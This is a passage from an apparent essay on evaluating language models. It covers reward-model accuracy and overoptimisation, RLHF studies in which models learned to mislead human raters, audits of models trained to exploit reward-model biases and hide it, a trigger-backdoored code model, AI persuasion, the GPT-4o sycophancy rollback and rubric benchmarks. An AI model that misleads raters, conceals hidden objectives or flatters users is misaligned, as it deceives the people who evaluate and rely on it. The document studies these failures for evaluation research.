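The best single predictor was accuracy on the human preference pairs. Overall, Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the final Arena scores. With only nine models, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 is probably too high because they compared many candidate measures. Predictions improved when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average, perhaps because training exploits any weak area.

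This is the strongest evidence for accuracy, but it comes from favourable conditions. DPO used a fixed set of responses from the starting model, so the reward models never scored what the tuned model wrote later. The votes used to measure accuracy also came from the same site as those used to measure success. Accuracy at picking correct answers predicted the Arena scores less well, and Frick and colleagues note that correctness and human preference do not always align.

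*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench benchmark, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six areas, the reward model must pick the one correct or suitable response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two. The sixth area uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks that the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Results on the two benchmarks also agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those the researchers had trained themselves. The researchers suggest that developers may have tuned their models for the first version.

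RewardBench 2 compares reward models' scores on its benchmark with their performance in two uses. The correlation was 0.87 across 113 reward models used for best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The relationship mostly disappeared when 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to roughly the same level, around the 60.3 that DPO achieved with similar data. But some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results because they were built on a different base model from the one being tuned, or because their training prompts differed from those used in tuning.

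Best-of-16 is an easy test because the reward model only chooses among responses that the starting model already writes. Reinforcement learning can move the tuned model much further from those responses. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good results but "not sufficient", and they advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

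*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the tuned model, and reward models of similar accuracy gave different results. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy was a weak predictor for reward models that write out their reasoning, too. A score that also accounted for the quality of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with performance after tuning on one dataset. A reward model that picks the right response for a bad reason may well pick the wrong one when the responses change.

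### Perfect accuracy and slow training

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor choice for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. One reward model might score three equally likely responses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another might score them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both have the same accuracy, but the second provides almost no training signal because its scores barely differ.

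Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses that the language model is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to improve the model by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

with other factors held constant. The variance in the second example is 900 times smaller, so this minimum time is almost ten times as long. Rescaling all the scores may not help, because a reward model can spread its scores widely over responses in general and still bunch together those that one particular language model writes. The best reward model therefore depends on the language model, which may be part of the reason for the mismatches that Malik and colleagues found.

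In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Razin and colleagues used a publicly available reward model as the ground truth. They trained several proxy reward models on its labels and also made a version of the ground truth with the same rankings but less separation between scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
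|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the language model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth with less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one proxy even raised the ground-truth score faster than training on the ground truth itself. After one pass, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, since the researchers deliberately included the perfectly accurate model. The average of variance and accuracy was the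 best predictor of improvement, with a correlation of 0.94.

The advantage of an inaccurate proxy is temporary. With longer training, the ground-truth score levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the scores, so accuracy matters more there, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how a wrong score can speed up learning. In a simple version of their model, each training step pushes a response up or down in proportion to its probability times its score minus the average score. Suppose a mediocre response has a probability of 50% and a score of 0.5, an excellent one has a probability of 1% and a score of 1, and the rest score 0. The average score is 0.26, so the mediocre response gets a push of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.26) = 0.12, while the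 excellent one gets only 0.01 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.0074. Training can then stall on the mediocre response for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives that response a score of 0, only the excellent one gets a positive push.

Other errors matter little, such as a wrong score for a response that the language model rarely writes before or after training. Shang and colleagues used these distinctions to weight a reward model's ranking errors by the harm they do. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the result of tuning better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

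### The difference from overfitting

Overoptimisation resembles overfitting in supervised learning. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overfitting is easier to detect, however. Testing a digit classifier on new images with new labels is enough to reveal it, because training the classifier doesn't change which digit an image shows or how a labeller reads it.

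To detect overoptimisation, the evaluator needs votes on what the tuned model now writes. New votes on the old responses would not reveal it, since the reward model may still rank those as accurately as before. If people dislike responses that the reward model scores highly, the developer can add the new votes to the reward model's training data and continue tuning. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ such rounds should raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, where $d$ is the total distance moved. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

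*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that failures in training and evaluation are correlated, because developers usually judge a reward model by whether people approve of the tuned model's responses, and the reward model was itself trained on human approval. If raters overrate a response as the reward model does, new ratings will not reveal the error.

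## Errors that human raters miss

Raters may share a reward model's mistakes because they are biased, for example toward confident or flattering answers, or because they lack the time or knowledge to check a response. A hidden error is a wrong answer that the rater cannot tell is wrong, to a question that has a correct one. In the refund program, for example, a double payment may be a hidden error for an untrained rater but not for an experienced programmer who has an afternoon to check the code.

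Suppose raters mark each response as correct or incorrect. They approve a share $t$ of the correct responses and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If a share $c$ of all responses is correct, the overall approval rate is

$$a = ct + (1-c)f$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct responses and 30% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 54% + 12%, or 66%. If tuning makes the wrong responses more convincing, so that raters now approve 50% of them, approval rises to 74% even though the model is still right 60% of the time. A second group of similar raters would also approve about 74%, so collecting new votes does not reveal the problem the way collecting new labels reveals overfitting.

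If each of nine independent raters has a 20% chance of noticing the double refund, a majority will notice it only 2% of the time, but at least one will notice it 87% of the time. An evaluator should therefore read raters' objections as well as count their votes, although this won't help if none of the raters can detect the error.

### Raters before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They chose two tasks with known answers and withheld those answers from the raters.

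The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the language model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. The second task used algorithmic programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's own tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

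Both language models had about 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, the researchers tuned one version with a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions and the arguments for them, and another with a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

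They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after tuning.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
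|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues report that false approvals rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS, a relative increase of about 60% on both tasks.

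The researchers calculated false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so harder questions do not explain the increase. Their sampling plan implies about 100 such questions per setup, which gives each increase a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on only ten raters. Nine of them made more errors after tuning, but the change was barely significant (p = 0.049).

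The raters' errors do not seem to come from carelessness. The programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. One of these programs passed all four of its rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The tuned model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the tuned version invented more plausible evidence and no longer argued for one option and then chose the other.

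As a control, the researchers tuned models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and they misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The three-minute limit may have been too short. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and the people who set the correct answers had no time limit. Raters with more time would presumably catch more errors, though the experiment did not measure how many more. But the limit was the same before and after tuning, so it does not by itself explain the increase. Three minutes is also longer than raters spend on much preference data, which Wen and colleagues describe as often coming from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on a comparison. They did not vary the raters' skill, so it is unknown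 whether experts would be misled as much.

### An attempt to replicate the result

A more damaging objection is that the training code was faulty. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found the problems while trying to build on the experiment, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the QuALITY stories, which were several thousand tokens long, to their first 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the tuned model gave the same letter about 98% of the time,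 whatever the question.

They then repeated the version with the general reward model, but provided the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the overoptimisation seen in the original did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, while the newer model or the added reasoning seems to have helped prevent the overoptimisation.

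This replication covers one of the three setups and does not include the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would wrongly approve the corrected model's remaining errors. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. They found that the training code for that model truncated about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

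Wen and colleagues defended the setup as realistic because people who rate long documents often cannot check them in full. This is true of many raters, but it does not justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The human data still show that a model rewarded for sounding right, with little opportunity to be right, can become much more convincing to people who are trying to find its errors, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in standard practice.

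### Measuring raters with known answers

The human half of the Wen experiment is an example of a known-answer test, in which evaluators give raters items whose correct answer they know and withhold. The test yields estimates of $t$ and $f$, and with these an evaluator can work back from approval to correctness by rearranging the earlier formula:

$$c = \frac{a - f}{t - f}$$

In the invented example, an approval rate of 74% with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.5$ gives 0.24/0.40, or 60%, the true figure. An evaluator who had measured $f$ before tuning and used the old value of 0.3 would get 0.44/0.60, or 73%, and would report an improvement that had not happened. The test therefore has to use responses from the tuned model, including a fair number of wrong ones. With 100 wrong responses, an estimate of $f = 0.3$ has a margin of about ±9 points. If raters approve correct and wrong responses equally often,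 the denominator is zero and approval can't be used to estimate correctness.

The known answers can come from slower and more careful work, as in QuALITY, or from a program that checks the response, as in APPS. The evaluator then knows which answers are right and can test raters on mistakes the model made on its own. But a correct final answer may rest on faulty reasoning, and this kind of test counts a rater as right for approving such a response.

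Evaluators can instead plant an error. For example, an evaluator could take a working refund program, delete the line that records a refund as paid, and ask raters whether the program works. The evaluator then knows about one fault and where it is, though the program may have others.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is an early OpenAI study of whether AI can help raters. People wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had put in each one. Other people then looked for flaws in these summaries and in ordinary ones written by people and models. The researchers could count the flaws that raters found in an ordinary summary, but not the ones that everybody missed. Because the intended flaw in each misleading summary was recorded, they could also measure how often raters found it.

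Planted errors are not a random sample of the errors a tuned model makes. People plant errors they can think of, while preference tuning tends to remove the errors raters notice and leave the ones they miss. A test with planted errors may therefore overstate how many natural errors raters catch. It can also understate the number, because a carefully disguised error may be harder to spot than an ordinary one.

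Automatic detection can also miss these errors. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on two models. Other researchers had deliberately trained the first to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and earlier work had reported a detection score of 99.3% on it, where guessing gets 50%. The second was Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-tuned model, and the probe did little better than guessing at detecting its errors.

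### Models with a planted objective

Auditors can also look for a fault in the model's general behaviour instead of in a single response. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. They asked four teams who knew nothing of the training to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

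Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how to build such a model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents which claimed that reward models have about 50 strange preferences, such as for recipes with chocolate or answers that end with a film recommendation. Next they used DPO to reward it for acting on all but five of these preferences. The model began to exploit those five as well, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, they had an automated interrogator try to extract a confession and trained the model to prefer answers that gave nothing away, which reduced confessions almost to zero.

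Two indirect methods that had sometimes worked on the original model failed on this one. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. A method's success on one model with a planted objective is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another model, even one with the same objective.

A larger test supports this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could make ten guesses about each model. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which sampled the model's continuations of many raw texts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded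 in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

Almost any preference vote would miss one of the 14 behaviours, because ordinary raters would see nothing unusual. The model gives only positive feedback to users who say they work at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat, but found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models once it could have them write the user's side of the conversation. The models tended to invent users from Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

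In all these audits, the researchers know what they trained the model to do, but not whether it has other faults. *AuditBench* acknowledges that an agent may report a real quirk of the underlying Llama model and get no credit for it. Behaviours planted by narrow training may also leave clearer traces inside a model than those that emerge gradually from ordinary training.

These detection rates affect how far a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that chance is 20% before the audit, and that the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find such behaviours 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 10%. If they find them 22% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 16%. Both estimates apply only if natural faults are as easy to find as the planted ones.

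### Critiques and debate

Raters may find more errors with help from a language model. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people could use or ignore a model's criticisms of each summary. With this help, they found about 50% more flaws, and they found the planted flaws in misleading summaries 50% more often. Most of the flaws they reported with assistance came directly from the criticisms. One summary, for example, placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

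A model that helps raters find errors may detect problems that it does not describe to them. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them as models improved.

Criticisms can also help raters find more flaws without improving their judgement. Suppose that without help raters approve 90% of correct responses and 50% of wrong ones, and with help they approve 70% and 30%. If half of the responses are correct, raters make the right decision 70% of the time in both cases, so the criticisms have only made them approve fewer responses. This is a risk because a model instructed to criticise will criticise even a perfect answer. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to estimate separately whether an answer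 had any flaw to criticise. A fair test of assistance includes correct responses and measures $t$ as well as $f$.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them. Researchers hope that an opponent will expose a false claim that the rater would have missed alone. Published findings on human judges are mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) later reported that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts, and Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

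In 2024, OpenAI again studied AI-written critiques, this time for finding errors in code. But Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assisted rating, unlike the one by Saunders and colleagues, do not test their methods on subtle, misleading errors. Raters need the most help with these errors, and a method that catches ordinary mistakes may still miss them.

### Persuasion without accuracy

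The language models that misled raters in 2024 were small even for their time. Current models are far more accurate, which leaves fewer errors for raters to miss, but they are also far more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured persuasiveness in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In most of these, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told participants which they were talking to. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

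The AI models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the gap was still 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own. In a separate experiment, an AI model increased donations to Save the Children, compared with a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

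The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 when restricted. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These figures compare only 13 group averages, so they don't prove that more claims cause more persuasion, but the experiment with restricted messages also suggests that they do.

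Participants could hardly tell accurate information from inaccurate information. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the participant's impression that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An automated system checked the claims, so some verdicts will be wrong. Random errors would weaken a real correlation, but they would have to be very common to reduce a strong one to 0.05.

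The study measured changes in opinion and donations, not ratings of an assistant's answers. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, whereas an assistant explaining a tax rule has no such instruction. Most of the effect faded within five to ten months. Among the participants Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, the AI's influence fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

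The result about learning bears most directly on evaluation. In these conversations, false claims gave users the impression that they had learned a lot as readily as true claims did, and that sort of impression leads users to vote for a response. A high approval rate for a long, informative answer is therefore weak evidence that the information is correct, unless someone has checked a sample of its claims against sources the model did not write.

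## Expert impressions and written grading criteria

To check a sample of claims, an evaluator has to know what kind of fault to look for. Experienced people who talk to a model for a few hours sometimes notice faults that nobody had thought to test for, but they often have only a feeling that something is wrong.

Such a feeling is a qualitative judgement that nobody has yet tied to a stated criterion. For example, a tester might read a reply to the question about the father with dementia and remark that it sounds like a hospital leaflet. A preference vote would record only that the tester liked another reply better. A rubric grade would record whether the reply met a criterion written in advance, such as "suggests a way to comfort the father". Evaluators can't count the leaflet remark straight away, as they can votes and grades, but it describes a fault that a vote would not describe and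 that the criteria may not cover.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which testers' impressions conflicted with the measurements. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

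Before release, the offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. The A/B tests, in which OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings and usage, also looked good. Internal experts tested the model too, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its tone and style felt "slightly off", but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

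OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that could block a model from wide use even inside the company. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests of its behaviour. Both cases involved formal tests, so they don't show whether a tester's unease alone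 would now stop a release.

### What each check could detect

| Check | Could have detected | Could not have detected |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Worse mathematics, coding or chat on prepared prompts | Sycophancy, because no test used for release decisions measured it |
| Safety evaluations | Help for malicious users, or bad answers about suicide and health | Excessive agreement with ordinary users |
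| A/B tests | Users disliking the model or using it less | Users liking the model because it flattered them |
| Expert testing | An unexpected change in manner | How often the change appeared, or how much harm it would do |

The A/B tests were the least independent of these checks, because OpenAI relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to test it.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since its published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged it and researchers had been measuring it since at least 2023. The testers had therefore noticed a side effect of a known fault. OpenAI had discussed this fault but had not yet made testing for it part of its release process.

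### How often an impression is a false alarm

The case for trusting OpenAI's testers is easier to make in hindsight. Jessica, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, concedes that a change of tone is harder to assess in advance than a specific piece of harmful information. She also doubts that experts' views of a model's personality are stable or indicate how risky an update is. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them favourable, and notes that many models feel a little strange.

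The weight that a warning deserves depends on how often testers give one about a sound model. If a share $p$ of updates has a serious fault, and testers object to a share $h$ of the faulty updates and a share $q$ of the sound ones, then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)q}$$

If 10% of updates are faulty ($p$) and testers object to 70% of those ($h$), an update they object to has a 61% chance of being faulty when they also object to 5% of sound updates, but only a 21% chance when they object to 30%. False objections also become more likely as testers are added. If ten testers each independently have a 10% chance of objecting to a sound update, at least one will object 65% of the time.

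OpenAI's account gives no false-alarm rate for its testers. OpenAI could estimate one by recording every tester's impression before each release and comparing it with what happened later, but the data would accumulate slowly. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year. Even if four were sound and testers objected to none of them, that would be weak evidence that false alarms are rare, since testers who object to half of all sound updates would still accept four in a row about 6% of the time. Also, if OpenAI blocks a release, no one can learn from ordinary use whether the warning was justified.

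A warning can be worth investigating even if it is probably a false alarm. With a 21% chance that the warning was real, spending a few days finding out what the testers had noticed would still have been much less disruptive than withdrawing a model from ChatGPT's users.

### Turning an impression into evidence

Open-ended testing is good at finding failures that nobody has listed, because testers can pursue anything that strikes them as odd. For the same reason, it cannot show how often a failure occurs. A tester who gets one flattering reply will try more prompts of the same kind, so the share of flattering replies in the session depends partly on the tester's curiosity. Open-ended testing also doesn't compare two models fairly, since each conversation takes its own course. A session without problems is only weak evidence that the model has none. If a fault appears in one conversation in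 200, a tester who has 100 ordinary conversations has a 61% chance of never seeing it.

Blinding makes an impression more credible by keeping the tester's expectations from influencing it. The evaluator presents the old and new models under neutral labels and in random order. If eight testers independently pick the new model as the strange one, guessing is an unlikely explanation, because eight people guessing at random would all pick it only 0.4% of the time. But experts may recognise a model from how it writes. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed the models' names from the files before professionals compared their work. They acknowledge that em dashes may still have given away OpenAI's models, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

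Testers should also write their notes before they talk to each other, so that six notes about excessive praise count as six separate observations.

An evaluator can then use the notes to decide what to measure. Suppose several testers mention the model's enthusiasm for bad ideas. The evaluator writes 200 new prompts in which a user proposes an unwise plan and runs the old and new models on them. Graders who don't know which model is which then mark every endorsement. If the old model endorses 20 plans and the new one 50, endorsements have risen by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The prompts have to be new because the testers singled out the original ones for the model's bad behavior on them.

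### Grading by rubric

The follow-up test has a single written criterion. A rubric is a list of such criteria with points attached. Experts write the criteria, a grader decides separately whether the response meets each one, and the evaluator adds up the points. *TheraAgent* (2026) describes the score on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, as the points earned divided by the most that a response could earn:

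$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

The table applies an invented rubric to two replies to the dementia question. Response A recommends gentle evasion and response B recommends telling the truth.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
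|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the news may cause fresh grief each time | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Suggests talking about the mother without mentioning her death | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Explains why some families prefer to tell the truth | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Advises calling a doctor if the confusion suddenly gets worse | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Misstates what a dementia drug does | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 23** | | **11 (48%)** | **15 (65%)** |

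A rater who only voted might have preferred A for its warmth and never considered the claim about the drug. With the rubric, the grader has to check that claim separately, and anyone who disagrees with the result can see which criteria earned or lost points. But the grader still has to know that the claim is false, and may miss the error unless the expert who wrote the criterion also recorded what the drug does.

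### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. Each conversation has its own rubric, with criteria such as facts to include or jargon to avoid. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

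Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two graders. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians who answered at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. Their actual agreement of 77.5% was about 36% of the way from chance to complete agreement. Raters who compared summaries of Reddit posts agreed 73% of the time, which was about 46% of the way from chance to complete agreement. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but experts clearly still disagree when a judgement is divided into written criteria.

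Differences in how strictly individual physicians graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Most of the rest was specific to the case. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Better-specified conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the disagreement is chance.

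The latest results come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it corrected on 22 September 2026 after finding a misconfiguration. The card also covers HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of tasks for clinicians. Because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. It deducts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional and 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, with a matching bonus for shorter answers.

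| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 51.8 | 57.7 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 57.2 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| HealthBench, adjusted | 56.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 58.4 | 58.7 | 55.6 | 56.9 |

Astra leads on HealthBench Professional with or without the adjustment. On HealthBench, it leads only with the adjustment, because its answers averaged 1,760 characters and Terra's averaged 2,285. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models and recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress.

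An average score can also hide dangerous answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

OpenAI has also used both benchmarks to compare models with doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians on HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 also outscored doctors on HealthBench Professional, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access. These are OpenAI's own results for written answers. Doctors rarely write long replies to such questions, and a score that rewards covering many points may favour a model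 that routinely writes them.

### GDPval

GDPval, also from OpenAI, covers office work in 44 occupations, from law to retail. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, rather than score it with a rubric. The experts didn't know which was which and spent over an hour on each comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting cases where only one of them called a tie as half an agreement. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

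Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the 2025 results on a public subset of 220 tasks. Experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. They also wrote down their reasons, which the researchers later sorted into groups. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A win rate alone would not have shown these separate strengths. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points when the researchers instructed it to check its files for formatting errors and avoid excess wording, so presentation clearly influenced the votes.

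Other experts then graded the severity of GPT-5's losses, which a win rate counts equally. Most often they called the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They judged about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they thought the model's work was better.

More recently, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2, an outside adaptation of GDPval. On the usual rating scale, this means Astra would win about 44% of their comparisons. Astra therefore lost to Sol on office tasks, although it had beaten Sol on medical rubrics. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may simply have done less work on each one.

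### Weights as value choices

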